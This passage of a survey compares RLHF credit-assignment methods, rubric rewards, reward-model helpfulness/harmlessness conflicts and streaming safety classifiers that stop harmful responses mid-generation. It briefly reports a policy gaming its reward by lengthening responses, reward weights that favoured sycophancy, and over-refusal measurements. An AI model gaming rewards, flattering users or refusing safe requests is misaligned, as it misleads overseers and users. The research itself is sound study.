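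The next step takes account of what the update will do. Making the sampled token more likely makes its competitors less likely, which helps only if the sampled token is better than they are. The credit $d_t$ is the estimated effect of this shift on the score. Suppose there are only two candidates, the policy gave the sampled token a probability of $p$, and its estimated lead over the other candidate is $\Delta$. The paper's formula then reduces to

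$$d_t = 2p(1-p)^2 \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is in units of the spread of scores in the group. If $p$ is 0.5, the credit is $0.25\Delta$. If $p$ is 0.99, it is about $0.0002\Delta$, because the policy has almost no probability left to shift. Credit therefore concentrates where the policy had a real choice. The weights come from a softmax over the response's $T$ tokens:

$$\tilde A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau)$$

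The token weights average 1, and in the main experiments the method sets $\tau$ so that each weight lies between 0.25 and 4. In one low-scoring response, the policy identified a search engine as Google, although the clues didn't support this. The word "Google" received a high weight, so training pushed its probability down more strongly.

Hu and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Using DATC instead of GRPO raised AlpacaEval win rates from 37.4 to 49.6 per cent for the base Qwen, from 9.7 to 12.6 for the base Llama, and from 21.6 to 27.1 for the instruction-tuned Llama. The instruction-tuned Qwen went from 72.8 to 73.7, a smaller change than the typical variation between DATC runs. Training with DATC took 6 to 9 per cent more GPU time than with GRPO.

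The weights must be assigned to the right tokens. When the researchers shuffled them within each response, the win rate for the base Qwen model fell from 49.6 to 32.6 per cent, below GRPO's. *RED* reports that its method still beat ordinary PPO after the researchers added random noise as large as the natural spread of the token rewards. The two results are compatible because the noise left the original signal in place, while shuffling destroys the match between weights and tokens.

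*S2T-RLHF* changes the text itself. For each sentence in a finished response, it makes up to three copies of the response with one word of that sentence missing, and the reward model scores every copy. A calculation from bargaining theory converts the changes in score into a share for each sentence. The shares are positive and add up to 1. A small network, which learns alongside the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In practice the method uses these shares to adjust the response's advantage:

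$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and the clip limits extreme ratios. Suppose a response with an advantage of 2 has two ten-token sentences, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and each sentence's share is divided evenly among its tokens. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, each token in the first sentence gets an advantage of 2.4 and each token in the second gets 1.6. A ten-sentence response needs up to 30 extra scores from the reward model.

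The paper trained Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and used PPO on the whole-response score as the baseline. It compared the two methods' responses using only models as judges, with no human raters. GPT-4o-mini preferred the new method's responses in about 53 per cent of comparisons and the baseline's in 36.5 per cent. A separate reward model gave a similar result, about 51 per cent to 39.5 per cent.

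Both methods keep the sign of the whole-response advantage, so if an above-average answer contains one dangerous instruction, they can reinforce that instruction less than the rest of the answer but can't penalize it. Prefix differences can, because a token that lowers the score gets a negative reward.

Altering a finished response also measures something different from a change in value. In the library example, replacing either sentence of a matching response with its counterpart for the other library lowers the score by the full point, so both sentences look equally important, even though the first only began one of two equally good answers. Gradients are also approximate here, because they describe the effect of tiny changes, and swapping one word for another is rarely a tiny change. Deleting a word can leave a sentence ungrammatical, so the altered response may differ from anything the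 reward model saw in training.

### Training a reward model to score segments

Yin and colleagues instead train a new reward model whose natural output is a score for each segment. They still use ordinary comparisons between whole responses. A new segment begins wherever the starting model is especially uncertain about the next token, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. The reward model scores each segment in light of the text before it, and the average of these scores is the score for the response:

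$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

where $K$ is the number of segments. Training adjusts the segment scores until these averages predict which response people preferred. During PPO, each segment's score is spread evenly over its tokens.

The reward model learns from average segment scores, while PPO maximizes their sum, so the two stages can rank responses differently. Four segments that score 1.0 each have a higher average than eight that score 0.8 each, but a lower total (4.0 against 6.4). The paper reduces this problem by subtracting from each segment's score the typical score at that point in a response, then dividing by the typical spread. With Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 31.1 per cent with this correction, 19.6 per cent without any normalization, and 27.1 per cent with ordinary whole-response PPO.

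When the researchers averaged the segment reward model's scores and used the result as a single reward for the whole response, the win rate was 27.2 per cent, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. The segment model therefore outperformed the ordinary one only when the policy received the segment scores separately.

### Labels from a stronger model's edits

An older approach brings in a second judge. In *TLCR* (2024), GPT-4 saw a prompt with the response people had chosen and the one they had rejected, and rewrote the rejected response with as few changes as possible so that it would match their preferences better. Software then compared the two versions. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced counted as negative, tokens that it added or put in their place counted as positive, and the rest were neutral. A network learned to predict these labels from the text up to and including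 each token. Its estimated probability $D_t$ that a token is positive became a reward between −1 and 1:

$$r_t = 2D_t - 1$$

Suppose people rejected advice about ibuprofen because it didn't mention ulcers. GPT-4 can insert a warning about them, and the words in that warning get positive labels. These labels mark the omission only in the edited version, and all the tokens in the original response may be neutral.

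The experiments used Llama-2-7B and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10, PPO scored 4.68 with a whole-response reward and 5.04 with the token rewards. Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 scored 4.89, so the degree of confidence helped somewhat. Five people also chose the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts, and the new method received 45 per cent of their votes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from an even split.

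Here, the training signal no longer comes only from whole-response judgments, because it also depends on GPT-4's interpretation of why people preferred one response. But GPT-4's edits didn't help by themselves. Ordinary PPO on comparisons between the rejected responses and their edited versions scored only 4.21. The network matched 81 per cent of the labels in a test set, but those labels also came from GPT-4's edits, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

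### Tokens against segments

Yin and colleagues compared several units under the same training procedure, with a separate reward model for each. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Language models judged both.

| Unit that gets a reward | Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard | Phi-3.1-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi-3.1-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
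|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 19.4 | 19.5 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 30.4 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 22.5 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 26.0 |

Segments did best in all six columns. Tokens beat whole responses in five of them, while sentences were better on one benchmark and worse on the other. The paper's explanation is that a reward model that can't look ahead has to score a fragment of a word before its meaning is clear. In one of its examples, the token-level model gave high rewards to a few letters inside a word.

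The idea is older than these results. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, cut a response wherever the token scores change sharply, then train only on the segments whose scores have the same sign as the score for the whole. Their analysis describes a trade-off. If every token has a true reward $r_t$ and its measured score contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then giving each of $K$ segments the average of its token scores produces an expected total error of

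$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t \in S_k}(r_t - \bar r_k)^2 + K\sigma^2$$

where $S_k$ is the set of tokens in segment $k$ and $\bar r_k$ is their average true reward. Longer segments average out more noise but blur real differences.

For four tokens with true rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the error is 4.5 when scoring the whole response, 2 when scoring single tokens, and 1 when scoring two segments of two tokens each. If the boundary between the segments is one token too early, their error rises to about 3.7, which is worse than for single tokens. This may be why scoring by sentence didn't reliably help Yin and colleagues, since punctuation may not fall where the quality changes. However, the formula assumes that each token has one true reward, and preferences between whole responses don't determine what that reward is.

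Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on a mixture of mathematics and general assistance. In evaluations by three annotators and GPT-4, their method raised the win rate by about 10 per cent compared with the same training without segments.

*S2T-RLHF* also tested versions that adjust credit only between sentences or only between tokens. During the first 1,000 steps, the training objective fluctuated between steps about a fifth as much with sentence credit as with token credit, although this difference was smaller than the variation in the measurements. Training with token credit moved the policy further from the reference policy later on and was more prone to early instability at high learning rates, but it reached a higher final reward. It is unclear which of the two versions wrote better responses, because the automatic judges gave conflicting results. The full method beat the sentence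 version by 19 percentage points and the token version by 7 when judged by GPT-4o-mini, but by 5 and 9 points respectively when judged by the reward model.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the length of training

The human evidence is mostly about helpfulness. Hu and colleagues' evaluators considered whether a response followed instructions and was correct, relevant, complete and clear. *TLCR*'s annotators saw prompts from a dataset that also covers harmlessness, but they gave one overall preference. *RED* measured harm separately, with a reward model as the judge. This work has not yet shown a gain in human ratings of harmlessness alone.

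It is also unclear whether local credit produces a better final model or only reaches the same quality sooner, because the experiments compare methods after a fixed amount of training. Hu and colleagues stopped after 250 rounds of writing and updating. Over the last 25 rounds, the base Llama model trained with their method averaged a reward of 14.1, compared with 7.7 for GRPO.

Prefix differences are a form of potential-based shaping, so they leave the best possible policy unchanged. If they produce a lasting improvement, ordinary training must be getting stuck or becoming unstable before it reaches that policy. Learned segment scores and GPT-4's token labels instead replace the original reward, so they can change which policy is best, for better or worse. In *TLCR*, for instance, when the researchers removed the negative scores, the policy learned to earn more reward by writing longer responses.

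Hu and colleagues proved only that a single small DATC update should raise the score at least as much as a GRPO update would, under a simplified model in which each position can change independently. They then compared real updates on 100 batches, starting from the same model each time, and DATC's update was better on all 100 by their gradient-based estimate. This is good evidence that DATC makes faster progress at the start of training, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare by the end.

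## Scoring different properties over different lengths of text

A reader can recognize a slur from one word but needs the whole response to judge whether it is complete. Training could therefore score each property over the length of text needed to judge it, then combine the scores, rather than use a single unit for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Wu and colleagues tested this idea early and directly in their 2023 study of fine-grained human feedback, in which workers marked errors inside responses.

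### Three kinds of error

The workers read answers to factual questions, each written from a set of supplied passages. They marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support, and noted missing information. Two workers rarely chose exactly the same boundaries for an error, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) contained something irrelevant and whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore scored relevance by sub-sentence and facts by sentence. They scored missing information over the whole text, because an omission has no words to mark.

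Each kind of error had its own reward model. The models for relevance and facts give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one. The model for completeness gives the whole answer a single number, which it learns from comparisons. The reward at token $t$ combines all three with the usual drift penalty:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T^k_j)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p_t}{p^{\text{ref}}_t}$$

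Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score for error type $k$ on segment $j$, $w_k$ is the weight of that error type, and $T^k_j$ is the position of the segment's last token. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so each score applies only at the last token of its segment. In the drift penalty, $p_t$ and $p^{\text{ref}}_t$ are again the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to token $t$.

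In the paper's example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model wrongly answers that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. With weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, the end of the first sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The end of the second gets 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1, where the last 0.3 is for completeness. A single preference score for the whole answer, here −0.35, would penalize the true sentence as well as the false one.

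The reward models process the whole answer before they score any part of it, so they can give a sentence a lower score for repeating an earlier one.

### Rewarding each sentence for its change in toxicity

One of the two experiments kept to a single property and changed only where the reward went. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, prompts known to draw out offensive text and let it write up to 48 tokens. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, rated the text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). In one version of the training, the finished text earned 1 minus its rating. In the other, each sentence earned the fall in the rating that it caused:

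$$R_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

where $P$ is Perspective's rating and $y_j$ is the $j$-th sentence. If the rating is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third, the second sentence gets −0.5 and the third gets +0.1. These differences telescope, so for a given prompt both versions rank finished texts in the same order. They differ only in how precisely they locate the toxicity.

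| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before this training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the worst rating among four samples, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower numbers mean more fluent text. Sentence rewards cut toxicity by more than half with almost no loss of fluency, and toxicity also fell faster during training.

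Part of the gain may come from a weak value model, which the researchers initialized from a smaller GPT-2 to save memory. Perspective provided both the reward and the toxicity measurement, so the result doesn't show how toxic people would find the texts. Toxicity is also well suited to scoring short pieces of text, because an offensive phrase is usually easy to locate.

### Question answering with three rewards

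The question-answering experiment used T5-large, another small model from an earlier generation. The baseline was PPO with an ordinary reward model, trained on the same workers' preferences between whole answers. Workers took about six minutes per question to give either kind of feedback.

On 200 test questions, workers judged the three-reward model's answers better overall in 61 cases (30.5 per cent) and worse in 49 (24.5 per cent), with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, but the baseline did not come out ahead even though it had trained on exactly this kind of overall preference. The three-reward model had a clearer lead on completeness, with 39 wins against 19. It also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text, while the baseline wrote more irrelevant text than the model it started from.

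The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9 per cent of the time, and the overall preference model 57.2 per cent. Both models read whole answers, so the length of text can't explain the gap. Completeness is a narrower question than overall preference and was probably easier to learn, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

The researchers then removed one reward at a time. The table shows the reward models' own ratings of the resulting answers.

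| Rewards used | Sub-sentences rated relevant (%) | Sentences rated factual (%) | Completeness score | Length (all three = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.27 | 100 |
| Without relevance | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.74 | 176 |
| Without facts | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.18 | 77 |
| Without completeness | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.12 | 92 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Without the completeness reward, its answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information.

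Changing one weight has a milder effect of the same kind. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the share of sentences rated factual from 76.0 to 86.0 per cent, but reduced the share of sub-sentences rated relevant from 63.7 to 42.5 per cent. A single preference score also has a balance between these properties built into it, but changing that balance would mean collecting new preferences.

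The experiment can't show which change produced the improvement. The baseline scored one property over one length of text, while the new method scored three properties, two of them over shorter stretches. No version scored all three properties on the whole answer, and none scored overall quality sentence by sentence. Both language models also had fewer than a billion parameters and wrote short texts, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current models.

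### Several scores for every sentence

Li, He and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the two changes in *2D-DPO*. They had GPT-4o score every sentence of the chosen and rejected responses on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, using a separate prompt for each so that one score wouldn't influence another. A sentence's overall score $s_k$ is a weighted average of these five scores.

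The method then changes DPO's loss. Let $\ell_k$ be the sum, over the tokens of sentence $k$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the shorter response has $N$ sentences, the method takes the $N$ highest-scoring sentences of the chosen response and the $N$ lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one. It pairs them up and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\beta\, s^{c}_k\, \ell^{c}_k - \beta\, s^{r}_k\, \ell^{r}_k\big)$$

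where $c$ marks the chosen response and $r$ the rejected one. Ordinary DPO makes one comparison per pair of responses, and this loss makes $N$. The paper also tested a version that scores each sentence for helpfulness alone.

| Method | Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 25.9 | 31.7 |
| Sentences, one aspect | 29.8 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 31.8 |
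| Sentences, five aspects | 30.3 | 31.5 | 27.0 | 32.1 |

Each step improves the results, but only slightly. The 95 per cent intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way, which is more than any difference in those columns. The sentence methods also learned from GPT-4o's scores, while DPO learned only from the preferences. The paper doesn't include a version with five scores for the whole response, which would have completed the comparison.

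Completeness and clarity didn't fit the scheme well. A response tends to become more complete as it covers more, and less clear as it grows longer and more repetitive. When Li and colleagues evaluated finished responses, they averaged the sentence scores for the other three aspects but used only the last sentence's score for these two, which comes close to scoring them on the whole response.

### Rubrics

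Since 2025, many researchers have scored each property separately while still judging the whole response. They use a rubric, a list of criteria usually written for one prompt, and a language model judge checks the response against each criterion. The judge's instructions in *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training models for research tasks, are typical: "Judge only the specified aspect(s), not any other qualities of the answer."

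Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula for combining the verdicts:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The sum runs over criteria rather than sentences, so a criterion can be about an omission or a contradiction between distant passages.

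*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) provides the cleanest comparison with a single overall score. A 72-billion-parameter judge model scored pairs of responses from 0 to 100, either once overall or once for each item on a checklist. In both cases, the researchers averaged 25 scores to reduce noise, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring response. The table also shows results from the same training with Skywork, an ordinary whole-response reward model.

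| Source of the scores | InFoBench | IFEval | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge, one overall score | 76.1 | 75.2 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge, checklist | 84.1 | 78.6 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 76.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two test general assistance. The checklist improved the model on all five, while the overall score made it slightly worse on each. Small programs also checked some checklist items, such as whether a required word appeared, but they explain only part of the gain, since the FollowBench result was still 73.8 without them.

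One example suggests why the overall score did so badly. When comparing Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?", the judge gave 100 to both a good translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

Skywork, which scores whole responses, still beat the checklists on both tests of general assistance, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The checklists also did worse on the safety pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where they picked the better response 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.0 per cent for Skywork. A checklist drawn from the user's request may leave out the reasons for refusing it.

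Gunjal and colleagues found a similar advantage in medicine. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, a model trained on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10 reached 23.9 per cent. A model trained with rubrics reached 35.9 per cent, or 32.0 per cent if the model writing the rubrics had no reference answers. The lower figure is the fairer comparison, because the judge giving the overall score had no reference answers either. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them.

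In this successful version, the judge read the rubric and then gave a single score, which worked better overall than the fixed weighted sum. A rubric may therefore help largely by telling the judge what to look for, and the verdicts don't have to remain separate numbers.

### What a weighted sum conceals

One of the paper's rubrics shows how a fixed sum can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units, but the safe answer is about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The criteria carry these weights in training:

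| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | not met | met |
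| Total, divided by 5.3 | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Both responses are invented. A recommends the full 780 units and supports it with careful arithmetic, while B recommends the safe dose without showing its working. If the judge accepts A's calculation, A scores slightly higher even though its answer is dangerous.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes the general problem that two very different responses can get the same total score by meeting different criteria. Rewarding only responses that meet every criterion avoids this, but a weak model may then never receive a reward to learn from.

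*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model from educational testing. The model treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, and accounts for how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from weak ones. Averaged over four datasets, the method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO. However, it assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, and helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict.

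### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one number

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied what happens when one reward model has to learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained some models on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, some on the harmlessness part, and some on both. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each kind of model picked the right response.

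| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| Refusing unsafe requests in XSTest | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| Answering safe requests in XSTest | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary requests (AlpacaEval, hard pairs) | 15.9 | 95.6 | 94.2 |

XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The harmlessness-only models preferred a refusal almost every time, whether or not the request was safe, and the helpfulness-only models did nearly the opposite. The mixed models were the best compromise, averaging 75 per cent over the two XSTest rows, against about 52 per cent for either of the other two kinds. But they lost most of the ability to prefer refusals of dangerous requests.

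The paper also reports that when at least one specialist was right, the mixed models were right an average of 57 per cent of the time on helpfulness tests and 62 per cent on harmlessness tests. This measure overstates the loss. If one specialist always prefers refusing and the other always prefers answering, one of them is right about every pair, even though neither can tell when refusing is better.

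The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons most active in each specialist on its own kind of data. The two sets overlapped by about 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons in only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

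The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed models. On harmlessness tests, the two specialists' activity tended to push the mixed models' judgments in opposite directions, but helpfulness tests showed no clear pattern. At least for harmlessness, the two aims seem to compete for the same parts of the network.

All these reward models were small, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and a larger network may be able to learn both aims. Skywork, which has 27 billion parameters and gives a single score, judged 93.0 per cent of RewardBench's safety pairs and 89.9 per cent of its hard chat pairs correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't test whether adding the two specialist models' scores would work better than using one mixed model.

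Even an accurate single score doesn't show which fault to correct. A needless refusal and a full answer to a dangerous question could both score −1. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave into 329 criteria. They scored responses on each of the 89 criteria most relevant to their experiments and used a weighted sum of those scores as the reward.

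When the researchers raised the weight on helpfulness, all three models they trained became both more helpful and more harmful. For the prompts they used, the more helpful response was usually the less safe one, so separate scores could not remove the conflict. But separate scores did let the researchers choose a balance between the two without collecting new preferences.

The separate weights also exposed a mistake: the weights fitted to one model's own preferences rewarded sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. The researchers could replace that reward with a penalty. Even a whole response is too little text to score sycophancy, because agreement in a single response may be sincere, so the judge compared the original with new responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion.

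### Splitting by property and splitting by position

A rubric can produce twenty verdicts on a response, but standard training adds them into one score and assigns the same advantage to every token. Narrower rubric questions can make the score more accurate, but they don't help the algorithm identify which words raised or lowered it.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, keep the verdicts separate for longer. For each criterion $j$, they compare the response's verdict $z_j$ with the average $\bar z_j$ for other samples from the same prompt, including the response itself:

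$$A_j = \frac{w_j\,(z_j - \bar z_j)}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad A = \sum_j A_j$$

Suppose a rubric for advice on ibuprofen has two criteria with equal positive weights, the right dose and a warning about ulcers, and half the sampled responses meet each one. A response with the right dose but no warning gets +0.25 for the dose and −0.25 for the missing warning. Its total advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from it in standard training.

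Like *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, CoCA gives more of a criterion's credit to the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most when the prompt includes that criterion. Suppose the dose criterion has a weight of 1.6 in the first half of the response and 0.4 in the second, and the warning criterion has the reverse. Each token in the first half then has an advantage of 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.3, and each token in the second half has −0.3. If the model would have added the warning near the end, most of the penalty for omitting it falls there.

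In CoCA, the verdict on the whole response still determines whether a criterion earns credit or blame. That verdict matters, because when the researchers trained the model only to imitate its own predictions with the rubric in view, its average over seven medical and scientific benchmarks fell from 55.3 to 50.4. Standard rubric training raised the average to 60.3, and CoCA improved on that method by an average of 4.2 per cent. Both methods judge the same criteria on the whole response, so CoCA's gain comes from where in the response it assigns credit.

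*Rubrics to Tokens* instead trains a separate network to find the tokens relevant to each criterion. If the user asked for no mathematical formulas, the penalty for including one falls mainly on the formula's tokens. The method adds these token-level scores to the advantage shared by all tokens in the response. Models trained this way followed instructions better than models trained with the other methods in the paper.

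Splitting a score by property and splitting it by position therefore solve different problems. The checklist experiment changed the questions but kept the unit of text being scored, while the toxicity experiment changed the unit but kept the question. Narrower questions help when a judge can't give a reliable overall verdict, as with the garbled translation. Assigning scores to smaller pieces of text helps when the verdict is reliable but the algorithm can't identify which words led to it, as with one toxic sentence in an otherwise acceptable text.

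## Scoring a response before it is finished

A rubric or a whole-response reward model scores a response after it is complete. Chatbots usually show their text as they generate it, so a safety check on the complete response either comes after the user has read any harmful part or makes every user wait. Streaming classifiers instead score the text at each new token or sentence to determine whether to stop the response. Guided decoding uses similar scores to choose the next token.

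### Training a streaming classifier from whole-response labels

The simplest method gives every prefix the label of the finished response. Suppose half the training responses are harmful, and "Here is" begins harmful and harmless responses equally often. The classifier then learns to score "Here is" at 0.5. If the score is meant to be the chance of harm, 0.5 is right for the training data but much too high in practice, because real users see far fewer harmful responses.

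Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic avoids this in a safeguard for its Claude models. A probe, which is a very small classifier, reads the internal activations that Claude computes anyway as it writes. Each training label covers a whole exchange, meaning the request and the response. The method averages the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a stop, and gives the loss at token $t$ the weight

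$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If $\tau$ is 1 and the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.99. In a harmful exchange, the two low scores cost almost nothing, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the score of 2 takes nearly the full penalty. That suits streaming, where a single confident mistake ends the response.

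The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a way to find the token at which harm begins. Several models continue each harmful response from every prefix. A token marks the start of harm if at least 85 per cent of the continuations from it are unsafe or controversial, and a separate judge, given only the text so far, also labels that text unsafe. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and earlier tokens are labelled safe.

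In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) drop the second judge and train their classifier, StreamGuard, to predict the average harmfulness of 16 continuations. Its running score is therefore an explicit value estimate. The score can be high before any harmful words appear, whereas Qwen3Guard's is meant to rise only after they do.

### A harmful claim, quoted and then refuted

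Suppose a user with diabetes asks whether cinnamon works as well as insulin. The model writes: "'Cinnamon can replace insulin' is a claim from a popular video. It is false, and stopping insulin can kill you." The table gives invented risk scores from two classifiers. One scores the text so far as if it were the whole response, and the other predicts the risk of the finished response.

| Latest text | Judged as it stands | Forecast |
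|---|---|---|
| "Cinnamon | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| can replace insulin" | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| is a claim from a popular video. | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| It is false, and stopping insulin can kill you. | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With a stopping threshold of 0.5, the first classifier stops the response right after the claim, while the forecasting classifier lets the model finish. If the text is already on the screen, stopping early leaves the user with the dangerous claim and no refutation.

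Forecasting doesn't remove the difficulty. A score of 0.30 means that of 100 responses with this opening, 30 go on to endorse the claim. A classifier that is given only the request and the text so far must score all 100 the same. Stopping there blocks 70 good responses along with the 30 harmful ones, and continuing lets all 100 through. One more sentence would be enough to tell nearly all the harmful responses from the good ones, but by then the user may have read the claim.

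The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If letting a harmful response continue costs $C_m$ and stopping a harmless one costs $C_f$, stopping at a risk of $v$ is better when

$$v > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 and the guard should stop a response that scores 0.30. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold should be somewhat higher if the guard can read another sentence before deciding.

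Real systems also wait for more than one flagged token before stopping a response. Qwen3Guard stops only after two flagged tokens in a row. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor, which stops after $k$ flagged tokens in total. Raising $k$ increased precision, the share of stopped responses that were harmful, from about 0.84 to 0.98. It also lowered recall, the share of harmful responses that the monitor stopped, from about 0.99 to 0.91.

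### Accuracy on partial and complete responses

Qwen3Guard has one version for complete responses and another for streaming, so the two can be compared fairly directly. On seven English test sets, the largest model's average F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 83.9 on complete responses and 81.1 when streaming. For the two smaller models, the streaming scores were 1.9 and 2.8 points lower.

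A classifier trained only on complete responses loses much more accuracy when it judges unfinished ones. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete responses and then had it judge every prefix. Its F1, averaged over harmful and harmless responses, fell from 92.8 to 78.6. It still caught 98 per cent of the harmful responses, but it wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 7 per cent. The Streaming Content Monitor, which also learned from token labels, reached an F1 of 97.5 and needed to see only 18 per cent of a harmful response on average.

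That last result probably makes the monitor look better than it is. A language model had labelled every sentence in the dataset, and the researchers kept a harmless response only if all its sentences were labelled harmless. If the labelling model marked a quoted claim as harmful, the researchers excluded the response that refuted it from both training and testing. The number of harmless responses fell from 29,564 at collection to 16,245 in the final dataset.

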